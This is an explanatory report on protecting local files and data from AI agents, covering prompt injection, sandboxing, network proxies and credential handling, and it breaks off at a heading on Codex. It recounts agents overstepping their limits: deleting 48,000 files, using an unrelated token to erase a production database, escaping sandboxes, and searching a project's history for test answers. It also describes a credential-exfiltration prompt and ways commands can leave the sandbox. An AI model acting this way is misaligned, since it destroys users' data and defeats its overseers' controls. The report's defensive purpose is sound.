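# System designs that protect local files and private data from mistaken or manipulated AI agents

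## How an AI agent can lose, damage or leak a person's files

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that turn its output into actions, such as opening a file, running a command or sending a message. Some agents run on the user's own computer, with access to tax records, family photographs and saved passwords. Such an agent can do harm by mistake, or because a stranger has manipulated it through text it reads. Developers train models to avoid both, with partial success, and also use ordinary software outside the model to limit the damage.

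Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize the contents of a folder. The folder holds a year's invoices, a tax return, a file of passwords, and an emailed document in which someone has planted instructions for an AI agent. Even this routine request can expose the user to nearly everything that can go wrong with an agent.

### The agent loop

A language model takes in text and puts out text. A harness, an ordinary program that sits between the model and the computer, makes it an agent. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle of exchanges between model and harness in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Other agents follow the same basic pattern.

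1. The harness assembles a prompt: standing instructions, a list of the tools available, a description of the working folder, and the user's request.
2. The model reads the prompt and returns either a finished answer or a tool call, which is a request for a single action, such as listing the files in the folder.
3. The harness carries out the tool call, or refuses it.
4. The harness appends the result to the prompt as text and sends the longer prompt back to the model.

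Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the model returns a message for the user instead of a tool call. In the folder task, the model would call a tool to list the files, then to read the first invoice, then the next one. A single request can involve hundreds of tool calls.

In this loop, the model never opens or changes a file directly, so ordinary code can always check an action at step 3, before it happens. But everything the agent reads is added to the same text as the user's request. Once the agent has opened every file in the folder, its prompt contains the request, the invoice totals, the passwords and the stranger's instructions. If the model runs on a company's servers, as it does for Codex, that text has also left the user's computer, even though nothing has gone wrong yet.

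### Borrowed authority and the confused deputy

An operating system decides whether a program may open a file largely by which user account the program runs under, and an agent runs under the account of the user who starts it. Wiesen writes in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that Codex "runs with the permissions of a real user by default", so without further limits it can do whatever the user can do. An agent asked to summarise one folder needs only to read that folder, but by default it could also delete the user's photographs or use a saved key to log in to their employer's systems.

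Security engineers met a version of this problem long before language models. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler (a program that translates source code into machine code) at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Customers could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the staff gave it permission to write to any file there, including the company's billing records. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write to that file, the operating system let it overwrite the bills.

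The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when it was written, but became dangerous when the compiler later gained the extra permission. Hardy argues that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and its own directory, and couldn't specify which one it was using for each file. Tymshare's engineers added a way to switch between the two, then found that some programs needed more than two sources of authority. Hardy preferred to use capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that each identify a file and carry permission to use it. A customer without a token for the billing file would then be unable to direct the compiler to it.

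An agent is the same kind of deputy, acting with the user's authority on text that other people wrote. Its position is harder because any sentence it reads can be the dangerous input, whereas at Tymshare that input was a file name in one known slot.

### What can happen to the files, and why

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder, divides security violations into unauthorised release of information, unauthorised modification, and unauthorised denial of use. For a person's files, these correspond to leaking, altering and destroying data. Denial of use is broader than destruction, since a crashed computer also keeps people from their files, but for an owner without a backup, deletion is its worst form. The three call for different responses. A backup can restore a deleted file but can't undo a leak, because nobody can take back a password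 list once a stranger has a copy. Alteration can be the hardest to notice, because an invoice with one changed account number looks like any other invoice.

Saltzer and Schroeder define "unauthorised" as "contrary to the desire of the person who controls the information". By this definition, an agent that deletes a user's tax return against their wishes is acting without authorisation, even though it runs as the user and so has permission to delete the file. Account permissions cannot distinguish what the user wants from what the user is allowed to do, so preventing such a deletion requires another mechanism.

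Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering account of the company's own agents, groups the causes of harm into user misuse, model misbehaviour and external attackers.

A user can cause harm through malice, carelessness or being deceived. Someone may approve a destructive command without understanding it, or paste in a prompt that appears to come from a colleague. In the second case, the model receives the instructions from the person it is supposed to obey. In February 2026 a researcher at Anthropic tested this kind of deception on the company's staff, and an employee ran the prompt.

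The model can also cause harm through its own error or overreach. It might misread the request to summarise the folder as a request to tidy it too, and delete files that look like duplicates. More capable models make fewer such mistakes, but Anthropic does not assume the risk will shrink, because those models are also better at finding ways to reach a goal that nobody thought to forbid. The company has seen its Claude models break out of a sandbox to finish a task, and search a project's history for the answers to a coding test.

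Finally, outsiders can attack through the files, web pages and tools that an agent uses. Some of their methods are conventional attacks on the software around the model, but one, prompt injection, is specific to language models.

A defence against one of these causes may not protect against the others. For example, a filter that finds the planted instructions in the emailed document will not stop the model from deleting "duplicates" without being asked. A rule that blocks the agent from deleting anything prevents deletions whatever the cause.

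### Prompt injection and the missing grammar

Prompt injection is text that gets an agent to follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when the text is in something the agent reads, such as a document in a folder, so the attacker doesn't need access to the agent. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, from December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score CVs and a candidate who hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it. The piece warns security professionals against equating prompt injection with SQL injection.

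The comparison is with SQL injection, an attack on databases. SQL is the language programs use to query a database. A carelessly written website builds its query by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, so a visitor who types SQL in place of a name can get the database to run it. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program first fixes the structure of the query, with blanks in it, and supplies the visitor's text separately. Because the instructions are already fixed, the database treats anything in the blanks as data.

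That works because a parser can use SQL's grammar to tell code from data. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that natural language has no such grammar. "Send the totals to the accountant" is an instruction if the user types it but data if it appears in an old email. A model receives instructions and data as one sequence, with no separate channel for instructions, and predicts what text should come next.

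Developers use labels to help models distinguish instructions from data. In the prompts that Bolin describes, each of the opening messages has a role, such as developer or user, that indicates how much weight the model should give to the content. Developers also train models to put instructions from high-ranking roles first. These methods make the model more likely to treat data as data, but they do not guarantee it as a parameterised query does. Narisetty and colleagues cite measurements by Zverev and others in which neither prompting nor further training reliably produced a usable separation between instructions and data. Blocking known attack phrases does not solve the problem either, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

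Nobody has proved that a fix is impossible. David C writes only that there is "a good chance" that none as complete as the one for SQL injection will ever exist, and Narisetty and colleagues quote OpenAI's view that the problem is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Many defences inside the model stop a large share of attacks, but they can't guarantee to stop every one, and an attacker who can plant many documents needs only one of them to work. Engineers know how to repair a compiler like Hardy's, but David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". The sensible course is to design the system so that a confused model can do little damage.

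### Limiting what the agent can reach

The principle of least privilege is long-standing advice on limiting damage. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that every program and every user "should operate using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", mainly because this limits the harm from an accident or error. The principle therefore applies even when there is no attacker. In the folder task, the agent would be able to read that one folder but not change or delete anything or access the network. A stricter reading would also exclude the password file. The principle is hard to apply because someone has to know in advance what the job needs, and people use agents largely for jobs whose steps they have not worked out.

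A system also needs a way to enforce privileges. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, Anderson (1972) described a reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that program may do. Anderson required that nobody be able to tamper with the monitor, that the system invoke it every time, and that it be small enough to test completely. These requirements are hard to meet. One Honeywell system of the day confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but suspended that check for most of the operating system's own work, including work on a user's behalf. Anderson considered treating the whole operating system as the monitor, but concluded that its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to test.

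An agent's tool calls are the natural place for a reference monitor. Narisetty and colleagues argue that the monitor should be a deterministic check, a rule in ordinary code that gives the same answer for the same input, because a second language model used as a guard is also vulnerable to injection. Many products instead ask the user to approve actions, but people who see many approval prompts tend to stop reading them.

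Other limits apply to the place where the agent's commands run.

- A **sandbox** is an environment in which a program can reach only the files, network addresses and system functions allowed to it. As Wiesen explains, the operating system starts the command with reduced permissions, and every further program that the command starts inherits them.
- A **container** gives a group of programs its own separate view of the file system while sharing the core of the host's operating system, the kernel. When Claude runs code for users of the claude.ai website, it does so in a container on Anthropic's servers, with files that last only for the session. The container uses gVisor, software that handles the programs' requests so that they do not reach the host's kernel directly. This code cannot touch the user's own disk, which makes it safe for the user's files and useless for organising them.
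- A **virtual machine** is a simulated computer with its own operating system, separated from the real one by a program called a hypervisor. Files on the real machine are invisible from inside unless someone deliberately shares them.
- **Egress control** limits where data may go over the network, often through an allowlist, a list of permitted destinations with everything else refused.

These limits protect against different harms. If the agent works inside a virtual machine that shares only the folder, it can't reach the rest of the disk, but it can still damage the invoices or read the passwords. Adding egress control doesn't stop it from reading the passwords, but leaves it far fewer ways to send them anywhere.

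### Three places to put protection

Anthropic sorts its defences by whether they act on the model, the environment the agent runs in, or the external content it reads.

Defences in the model include training, standing instructions and classifiers, which are models that sort inputs or actions into classes such as "allow" and "block". Only these defences can take the meaning of a request into account, and they have become strong. Anthropic reports that in a test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.1% of the time with a single attempt and 5–6% of the time when they could adapt over 100 attempts. But these defences only influence what an agent tends to do. They are also weakest when the harmful instruction comes from a deceived user, because the instruction looks ordinary.

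The environment sets a hard boundary regardless of the cause. If a password never enters the sandbox, no user, model or attacker can get it out. But the boundary does not distinguish harmful actions from legitimate ones inside it, and each permission that makes an agent more useful leaves a gap. For example, if the user also wants the agent to send the invoices to an accountant, some route out of the computer has to be open, and a check on the destination alone will pass the password file as readily as the invoices.

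The third place is the content itself. A harness can scan documents and tool results before the model sees them, or restrict the tools that fetch them. Vetting the tools is not enough, because even a sound connector to a code-sharing site can deliver a page with hostile instructions in it. David C recommends a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which an agent that processes text from some party keeps only the privileges that party would have. After opening the emailed document, the agent in the folder could do no more than the stranger who wrote it. That would defeat the planted instructions, but it would also stop the agent from reading the remaining invoices unless the system could keep the stranger's text separate from the rest of the work.

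Anthropic prefers to inspect content as it arrives, even though this slows the agent and misses some attacks, because the log may contain no sign of an attack afterwards. When hostile text leads an agent to send data out, the log records only a successful, authorised request.

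## The deletion of 48,000 files by a coding agent in September 2026

In September 2026 a developer reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had deleted 48,218 files from a working project on Windows in 103 seconds. The developer had asked for routine maintenance, and the agent wrote and ran a faulty clean-up script. No attacker or planted text was involved.

The coverage is based on a single Reddit post by the developer. The post had disappeared by the time TechRadar published *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* on 25 September. Antipov (2026) reported the incident in more detail for the Russian site SecurityLab in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, and noted that nobody had independently confirmed the scale of the loss. The figures below are therefore the developer's own.

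### The request and the loss

The project was software for analysing historical stock-options data. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, the agent completed most of its repairs but made its mistake while rebuilding a test environment. Antipov calls this refreshing a mirror, a second copy of the project. The existing script could not update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote a replacement script to delete the old copy.

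The mirror contained 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that point to other folders. According to the developer's analysis, the script followed the junctions and deleted the contents of the folders they pointed to, but left the junctions in place. Its log recorded 55,550 deleted files. Of these, 7,332 belonged to the old mirror, and the developer attributes the other 48,218, or 87%, to the live project.

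The agent then told the developer to stop and read because it had broken something. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) calls this message an apology. The script had already finished, so the message came too late to help.

The script also damaged the folder where Git, a version-control program, keeps a project's history. SC Media UK reports that the history was unrecoverable, and the developer admitted having no up-to-date copy on another server. Neither Antipov nor SC Media UK mentions any files recovered by other means, or any reply from Anthropic.

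They also leave out which permission mode was on and whether the agent ran in a sandbox. According to Anthropic's *Claude Code*, a product page, the agent needs explicit permission before it modifies files or runs commands, but users can relax this. The developer may have approved the script or chosen a mode that didn't require approval. An approval prompt might not have helped much, because clearing out the old mirror was a reasonable step in the job and the danger depended on junctions that a reader of the script could easily have forgotten.

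Antipov points out that Claude Code's built-in sandbox does not work on Windows without WSL2, a Linux environment that runs inside Windows. If the agent was running directly on Windows, no built-in sandbox was available.

### How a junction leads out of a folder

A junction looks like an ordinary subfolder but leads to a folder somewhere else on the disk. Developers use junctions to make the same files appear in two places without storing them twice.

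Suppose `C:\Project` holds some code and a large folder of price data, `C:\Project\prices`. A test copy, `C:\Mirror`, duplicates the code, but to save space its `prices` folder is a junction to `C:\Project\prices`. The disk holds only one copy of the file `2019.csv`, so deleting it through either path, `C:\Mirror\prices\2019.csv` or `C:\Project\prices\2019.csv`, destroys it.

To delete a folder, a program usually deletes the files in it, does the same in each subfolder, and then removes the empty folders. When it reaches a junction, it should remove the pointer without following it. If it treats the junction as an ordinary subfolder, it follows the pointer and starts deleting the live price data. Every path it handles still begins with `C:\Mirror`, so the paths look correct.

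### Checking where a path really leads

To enforce a rule that allows deletion only inside `C:\Mirror`, a sound check first finds the file's real location by following every junction and link in its path, then tests whether that location is permitted. The path `C:\Mirror\prices\2019.csv` leads to `C:\Project\prices\2019.csv`, so the check refuses the deletion. A check that only compared the path's text with the rule would allow it, and the live file would be deleted.

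A check that does this in the right order can still fail. It has to compare whole folder names, or a rule that allows `C:\Mirror` will also allow `C:\Mirror-old`. It has to treat a junction differently from the files it leads to, because the junction itself is in `C:\Mirror` and the script may need to remove it. It also has to ensure that the location can't change between the test and the deletion, since another program could replace an ordinary folder with a junction.

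The operating system handles each deletion separately, so a limit enforced there also applies to scripts. The harness handles tool calls, and a single call can start a script that deletes 55,550 files. A harness that inspects only the call can't check the individual paths. The agent could write the check into its script, but then the protection depends on the same code that may contain the mistake.

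Other users have reported agents deleting files in the wrong place. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user describes losing about 240 GB to the Codex agent. The user had redirected personal folders such as Downloads and Documents to a second drive, then asked the agent to move some source code there. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* attributes the loss of the home directory to a clash between variables. These individual reports don't show how often such losses happen. But a limit on the real location of the files an agent can delete would apply in all these cases, however the agent got the wrong path.

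### The PocketOS database

On 24 April 2026, five months before the September deletion, an agent destroyed production data at PocketOS, a small company whose software handles reservations, payments and vehicle assignments, mainly for car-rental businesses. The data was not on the user's computer. The company's founder, Crane, described the loss in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

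The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. While working in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the service for testing, it found a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's database. This required an API token, a secret string that authorises a program's requests, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to manage domain names, but the token could also be used to delete volumes.

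The volume held the production database, which customers relied on. Railway's system deleted the volume without asking for confirmation, and this also deleted the volume's backups. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

The next morning, rental businesses had no record of the people who arrived to collect cars. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping the businesses reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage, but this seems to be a misreading. In Crane's account, PocketOS had waited 30 hours without learning whether Railway could recover the data, and the businesses were by then working from the old backup.

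The agent's written rules prohibited destructive actions that nobody had requested. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Its answer is weak evidence about the cause, because a model writes such an explanation after the event and may just produce a plausible story. It is clearer that the rules failed to prevent the deletion, and Crane concludes that system prompts, the standing instructions a vendor gives the model, are "advisory, not enforcing".

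Railway published its own account a few days later. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab agrees that the agent found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume. Crane and Railway had reason to blame each other, so their agreement makes this sequence of events much better supported than the Reddit case. Abdelwahab adds that Railway had recovered the database with all of PocketOS's data. The deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable, but Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site, whatever the customer's settings.

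Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be restricted at all. Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds, including one limited to a single project and environment, but concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious. In both accounts, the token could do far more than manage domain names.

At the time, Railway kept deleted volumes recoverable for 48 hours, but only if they were deleted through its dashboard, the web page where customers manage their services. The agent used the API, the interface for other programs, which deleted volumes immediately. Railway's staff knew about the gap. In *Postgress volume lost*, a support thread about a volume deleted on 13 April, an employee told another customer that the 48 hours applied only to the dashboard. After the PocketOS loss, Railway extended the delay to the API and to the deletion of backups. Tom's Hardware took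 the company's post as an apparent admission of some responsibility.

### What would have prevented or repaired each loss

A limit on writing outside the workspace might not have saved the stock-options project. The developer had asked the agent to repair the live code, so the live folder was probably inside the workspace. In that case, even a check that followed every junction correctly would have allowed the deletion. The limit would have had to let the clean-up script delete files only in the mirror. Applying least privilege to a single step in this way is a lot of work if a person has to set the limit each time. A simpler option is to restrict deletion separately from other changes. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic added deletion protection to Cowork, its agent for office work, after a user accidentally removed files.

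At PocketOS, keeping the token out of the agent's reach would have helped. A token restricted to staging should also have prevented the loss, even if the agent had found it. A write limit would have made no difference, because the agent deleted nothing on the local disk.

Abdelwahab recommends connecting agents to Railway through a server the company runs for them. The user logs in through a browser and chooses which projects the agent may reach, and the server issues short-lived tokens that are not stored on the disk. Abdelwahab overstates the protection by writing that because this server offers only a fixed set of tools, an agent can't "go rogue". An agent can misuse any tool that changes data, and an old token left in a file would still work. Better handling of tokens would not have prevented the September deletion, because the agent needed only the developer's ordinary access to the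 disk.

Crane also wants destructive requests to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete alone, such as a reply to a text message. This would have given PocketOS a chance to stop the deletion. It is stronger than an approval prompt inside the agent's program because it applies even when the request comes by a route the program's designers did not expect.

Developers usually protect code with a version control system such as Git, which saves snapshots of a project, called commits, and can restore any of them. But Git normally keeps these commits in a hidden folder inside the project, which is why the September script could damage the files and their history together. A copy on another server would have let the developer restore everything committed and uploaded, but not later edits or data files never added to Git.

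An agent can also destroy work by using Git itself. yurukusa's *Three Claude Code data-loss incidents from destructive git in fourteen days* collects three reports, filed between 25 April and 8 May 2026, of Claude Code wiping out uncommitted changes with Git commands. Git also does little to protect a live database like the one at PocketOS, where new reservations arrive all day and nobody commits them.

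That kind of data needs a backup the agent cannot delete. Crane objects to calling a copy a backup if it disappears with the original. For one common type of database, Railway offers an alternative that continually copies the record of changes to separate storage and can restore the database to any moment within a set period. This copy should survive the loss of the volume, but separate storage is not enough if the same credential can erase both. Tom's Guide's *'I guessed instead of verifying'* therefore recommends offline backups with no connection to the main development environment. The same advice applies to a personal computer, where an agent running as the user can usually delete files from a plugged-in backup drive.

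A delay before permanent deletion costs less than a second copy and covers many accidents. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes of the loss, so a 48-hour delay would have been more than enough. It would not save a file that nobody misses until the following week. The Windows Recycle Bin is a similar safeguard, but scripts usually bypass it.

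## Claude Code: operating-system limits on files and network

Claude Code, the agent in the September deletion, has an optional sandbox for the commands it runs on the user's computer. The operating system enforces the sandbox's limits on file and network access. Anthropic introduced the sandbox in October 2025, after approval prompts had proved a weak safeguard.

### From approval prompts to a sandbox

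At launch, Claude Code could read files freely but had to ask before writing a file, running a command or using the network. Anthropic considered this workable because most users were developers, who could read a command and judge its risk. Within weeks, users were tiring of the prompts, and they approved nearly all of them.

Even an attentive user sees only a command's text before it runs. In Manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before its file tools access files outside the workspace. But Anthropic warns in its security documentation that an approved shell command can write anywhere the user's account can.

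Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* announced the sandbox, in which the user sets limits in advance and the operating system applies them while a command runs. Claude Code can then run commands within those limits without asking. Anthropic also published the sandbox's source code, so outsiders can inspect it.

The announcement reports that sandboxing "safely" reduced permission prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal use. This figure doesn't show how many harmful actions the sandbox stopped, whether any of the eliminated prompts would have caught one, or whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully. The announcement doesn't give the number of users, the period covered or any measurement to support the word "safely". Users outside the company may see a different reduction, because the number of prompts depends on the work and the settings.

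### One command inside the sandbox

Suppose the agent in the folder task writes a script that adds up the invoices, converts foreign currencies using rates from a website, and saves a summary. The user has turned on the sandbox in auto-allow mode, so most sandboxed commands run without a prompt.

Before running a command, Claude Code checks its text against the user's rules and blocks it if a rule forbids it. Otherwise, Claude Code runs the command inside a sandbox. On macOS, the sandbox uses Seatbelt, a part of the operating system that checks what a program tries to do against a set of rules. On Linux, it uses bubblewrap, a tool that gives a program its own view of the file system and lets it write only to permitted folders.

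The script reads the invoices and starts a second program to extract text from the PDF files. As a child process, the second program inherits the script's limits.

The script can save its summary because the file goes in the workspace. If a mistake made the script save it to the user's photographs folder instead, the operating system would block the write and return an error. A link from the workspace to that folder would not get around the block. Anthropic notes in its guide to isolated environments that Seatbelt checks the path a link leads to. Under bubblewrap, the link would lead to a part of the disk that the script can't write to.

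The script needs network access to get the exchange rates, but it can't connect directly. On Linux, it runs in a separate network namespace, a private network environment with no connection to the user's real one. On macOS, Seatbelt by default blocks all connections except the one to Claude Code's proxy, a program that relays network traffic. Claude Code runs the proxy on the user's computer but outside the sandbox, where the script can't alter it.

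The proxy compares the requested site's name with lists of allowed and denied domains. If the currency site is on neither list, the outcome depends on the permission mode. In Manual mode, the script waits while the user decides. In auto mode, Claude has to name the sites a command needs, and a classifier reviews them together with the command. Any approval lasts only while the command runs.

An allowed domain name can still point to an address that should be blocked. The proxy therefore looks up the name's network address and refuses the connection if the name leads only to loopback addresses, which point back to the user's own machine, or to certain other local addresses. Anthropic added the loopback check in a recent version; before that, the proxy connected to whatever address an allowed name gave.

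Some programs, including most database drivers, ignore the proxy settings, so they can't connect from inside the sandbox, even to an allowed site. This protects the user's data, but it gives people a reason to run those programs without the sandbox.

### What the defaults allow

The sandbox is off by default. A user can turn it on for one project or all projects, and an organisation can require it for its staff. It runs on macOS, Linux and WSL2, but not directly on Windows. If the sandbox can't start, for instance because a Linux package is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it unless it is configured to exit instead. Auto mode, now the usual starting mode in the terminal, does not turn the sandbox on.

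Once the sandbox is on, Anthropic's documentation from October 2026 gives these defaults:

| Access | What a sandboxed command can do by default |
|---|---|
| Reading | Read almost the whole computer, including files that hold credentials |
| Writing | Write to the workspace, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added, except for certain protected files |
| Network | Reach no outside site until the user allows it or the permission mode admits it |

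By default, any command can read the user's private files. Users can block access to particular files, or use a setting that blocks commands from reading the home folder and other places where people keep their files. But the sandbox has no built-in list of credential files to block, so users who block files individually have to know where each program keeps its passwords and keys.

The default limit on writing protects the rest of the disk from a faulty script but does little to protect the workspace. In auto-allow mode, a command can change or delete files there without a prompt, even in Manual mode, where the editing tools would have to ask. Turning on the sandbox can therefore remove a chance to catch a mistake like the September deletion. Claude Code still asks before running deletion commands that it recognises as aimed at critical locations, but a script can delete files without looking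 like a deletion command.

Inside the workspace, the sandbox protects the files that control Claude Code and some other programs. For Git, it protects the configuration and the hooks (scripts that Git runs automatically) but not the stored commits, because Git must be able to write there to save new ones. A sandboxed command could therefore still destroy a project's history along with its files.

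As an exception to the network default, the proxy allows unlisted sites in the mode that skips permission prompts. The user or an organisation can prevent this by turning on a strict allowlist, which makes the proxy refuse every unlisted site in every mode.

### Tools and commands outside the sandbox

The sandbox applies to shell commands and the programs they start. Claude Code's web tools and its built-in tools for reading, writing and editing files follow permission rules instead. If a user sets the sandbox to deny access to the password file, the Read tool can still open it. A permission rule against reading the file is the better choice because it blocks the Read tool, and Claude Code also applies it when building the sandbox. The sandbox's list of allowed domains does not limit the tool that fetches web pages.

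Other parts of Claude Code run with the user's full access. These include hooks, which are commands the user sets to run at certain points in a session, and local MCP servers, which are programs that connect the agent to other tools and data. When Claude controls the screen, it works on the user's real desktop.

On 30 October 2026, Anthropic added a setting that makes the file-editing tools refuse paths outside the workspace in every permission mode. The setting does not restrict reading. Users can run all of Claude Code inside the sandbox software, a container or a virtual machine, so that its file tools, hooks and local servers come under the same limits. Anthropic says the command sandbox alone is not enough for fully unattended work.

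Running everything inside the sandbox software protects files less completely on Linux than on macOS. On macOS, the software checks its list of protected files at each write. On Linux, it builds the list once, when the session starts, so it does not protect the settings of a project that the agent downloads later. Anthropic advises users to review what an unattended session has created.

Claude may also ask to rerun a command outside the sandbox after it fails inside. In Manual mode the user decides, in auto mode a classifier decides, and in the mode that skips prompts the command runs without approval. A rule that approves a command in advance also approves this second attempt, so a user who expected the command to stay in the sandbox may have allowed more than they intended. Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user's approval can get a command out of the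 sandbox this way. A strict mode disables retries outside the sandbox.

Users can also list commands that always run outside the sandbox, which they may need for tools that don't work inside it, such as Docker. Users can easily make this list too broad. If a listed command runs a file from the workspace, Claude can edit that file first and so choose what runs with the user's full access.

Claude Code once processed some of a project's settings before the user had agreed to trust the folder, which could let a downloaded project run its own code at startup. Anthropic changed Claude Code to wait for the user's agreement. After the user agrees, a project's settings can still loosen parts of the sandbox unless the user or an organisation has locked them.

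### Why file limits and network limits need each other

If only file access is limited, an agent under an attacker's control can still send out anything it can read. By default, that includes the user's SSH keys, which are used to log in to other computers. Blocking access to the keys would protect them, but the agent has to read the invoices to do its job. Only the network limit can keep a sandboxed command from sending the invoices to a stranger.

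With network limits but no file limits, the agent can't send the invoices out directly, but it can change files that other programs use. For example, it could alter a program that the user later runs outside the sandbox with normal network access. It could also rewrite Claude Code's settings to give itself more access the next time Claude Code starts. To prevent this, the sandbox protects settings files even inside the workspace.

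Anthropic lets users turn off the file limits and keep the network limits, but warns that commands could then widen their own access on a later run. A project's own settings cannot turn off the file limits. Smaller exceptions carry a similar risk. Letting commands write to one more folder can undo a network restriction if that folder holds programs that run outside the sandbox.

### The February 2026 exercise

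In the internal exercise mentioned earlier, an Anthropic employee ran a malicious prompt that consisted mostly of routine instructions. One request in the prompt led Claude to read the employee's saved credentials for Amazon's cloud service and send them to an outside address. Anthropic then ran the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the credentials 24 times.

The result measures how reliably Claude followed the instructions in one prompt. It does not measure how many employees would run such a prompt or how often other prompts would work. The 96% success rate is far higher than the rates Anthropic reports for injections hidden in content the agent reads, because these instructions came from the user and Anthropic's defences in the model had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic says a human contractor handed the same script would have done the same.

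File and network limits still work no matter who gave the instruction, because file limits can keep the agent from reading the credentials and network limits can keep it from sending them. Anthropic concludes that only these limits protect against such an attack.

The sandbox's current defaults would provide only part of this protection. A sandboxed command could read the credentials, so the network limit would have to stop the leak. In Manual mode, the proxy would prompt for approval of the unfamiliar address, but the same employee who had just been deceived would make that decision. A strict allowlist without that address would block the connection regardless of what the employee thought. Anthropic does not say whether the sandbox was on during the exercise.

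Afterwards, staff shared the prompt that had worked in the company's Slack, a workplace chat service, and someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. The prompt was written to deceive a person, but it could now reach an agent as an indirect injection. Anthropic added a marker to the discussion so that the company would notice if an agent picked up the text.

### What reaches the model's provider

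The network limits do not apply to Claude Code's own connection to the model. Anthropic states that any file Claude reads goes to the company, or to another provider the user has chosen, with or without a sandbox. This matters to users whose files must not leave their computers.

A command can use a file without the file's contents entering the prompt. If a script adds up invoices and prints only the total, the harness sends the model only the total, but if the script also prints each invoice, the harness sends those contents too. The user can't rely on the script to print only the total, because the agent writes it and may read the invoices to fix an error. To keep a password file from the model provider, the user has to block both commands and file tools from reading it, or move it somewhere the agent can't reach.

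### The claim of full isolation

In the 2025 announcement, Anthropic wrote that with sandboxing "even a successful prompt injection is fully isolated" and could not affect the user's overall security, and that a compromised Claude Code could not steal SSH keys. In May 2026, Anthropic still wrote in its documentation that the sandbox "ensures your system remains secure" after an attacker manipulated the agent. By October, it was telling users that sandboxing "reduces risk but is not a complete isolation boundary".

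The later wording is much more accurate. An injected agent can damage the workspace without leaving the sandbox, use tools that the sandbox doesn't cover, or get a user to approve running a command outside it. The promise about SSH keys depends on the network limit, since commands can read the keys by default.

The proxy allows or blocks a connection based on the site name a program gives it, and by default it does not decrypt the traffic. Anthropic warns that a program could disguise its real destination, and that allowing a broad domain such as github.com can let private data out. Data can leave through an approved address even when the proxy works as designed, as happened with Cowork.

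In its review of its products, Anthropic reports that the established isolation tools worked and that the flaws were in the software the company had built around them. This is the company's own assessment, but it fits the published cases, which do not show a failure in Seatbelt or bubblewrap. An organisation that wants stronger protection can run its own proxy to decrypt and inspect the traffic, but it must then maintain and trust more software.

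### Cloud sessions and credentials the agent never sees

Claude Code can also work in the cloud, by default in a new virtual machine on servers that Anthropic manages. The machine holds a copy of the user's project. To save its work, the agent often needs to send code to GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. Sending the code requires a credential.

Anthropic keeps the user's GitHub token outside the virtual machine. Inside the machine, Git uses a short-lived credential that works only for that session. When Git contacts GitHub, the request goes through a proxy, which checks this credential and replaces it with the real token. An attacker who made the agent send out everything in the virtual machine would get the code but not the token.

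The agent can still use the token's authority through the proxy, so the proxy also has to restrict what the agent can do. In 2025, Anthropic gave the example of a check that allowed changes only to the branch, or version of the code, set for the session. According to Anthropic's documentation from November 2026, the proxy does not limit which branches the agent can update, but it blocks branch deletion and limits requests through GitHub's programming interface to the projects attached to the session. To protect the main version of the code, users have to set rules on GitHub. Those rules won't help if the access they gave Claude Code lets it bypass them.

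Users can store keys for other services in a similar way. A proxy adds the key after a request leaves the virtual machine, and only for sites the user has listed. Keys stored as ordinary environment variables do not get this protection, and any command in the session can read them.

The sandbox on a user's own computer can do something similar, called masking. Commands receive a placeholder, and the proxy replaces it with the real credential in requests to permitted sites. The proxy must decrypt the traffic to do this, which requires an experimental setting. On macOS, Claude Code can mask credentials in environment variables but not in files, so it blocks commands from reading any file set to be masked.

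Other data can still leave a cloud session even when credentials are kept outside it. The default allowlist includes broad groups of addresses at Amazon's and Google's cloud services, where outsiders can also rent storage. A user can disable network access, but Claude Code still has to contact Anthropic's servers, and Anthropic warns that data may leave through that connection.

Some private files may enter the virtual machine when the session starts. If the project isn't on GitHub, Claude Code can upload it from the user's computer, including its history and any uncommitted changes to files that Git tracks. On macOS and Linux, it leaves out uncommitted changes to files whose names suggest credentials or keys, but on Windows without WSL it uploads those too. On any system, the upload includes passwords committed to the project.

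## OpenAI Codex: a sandbox for Windows, macOS and Linux

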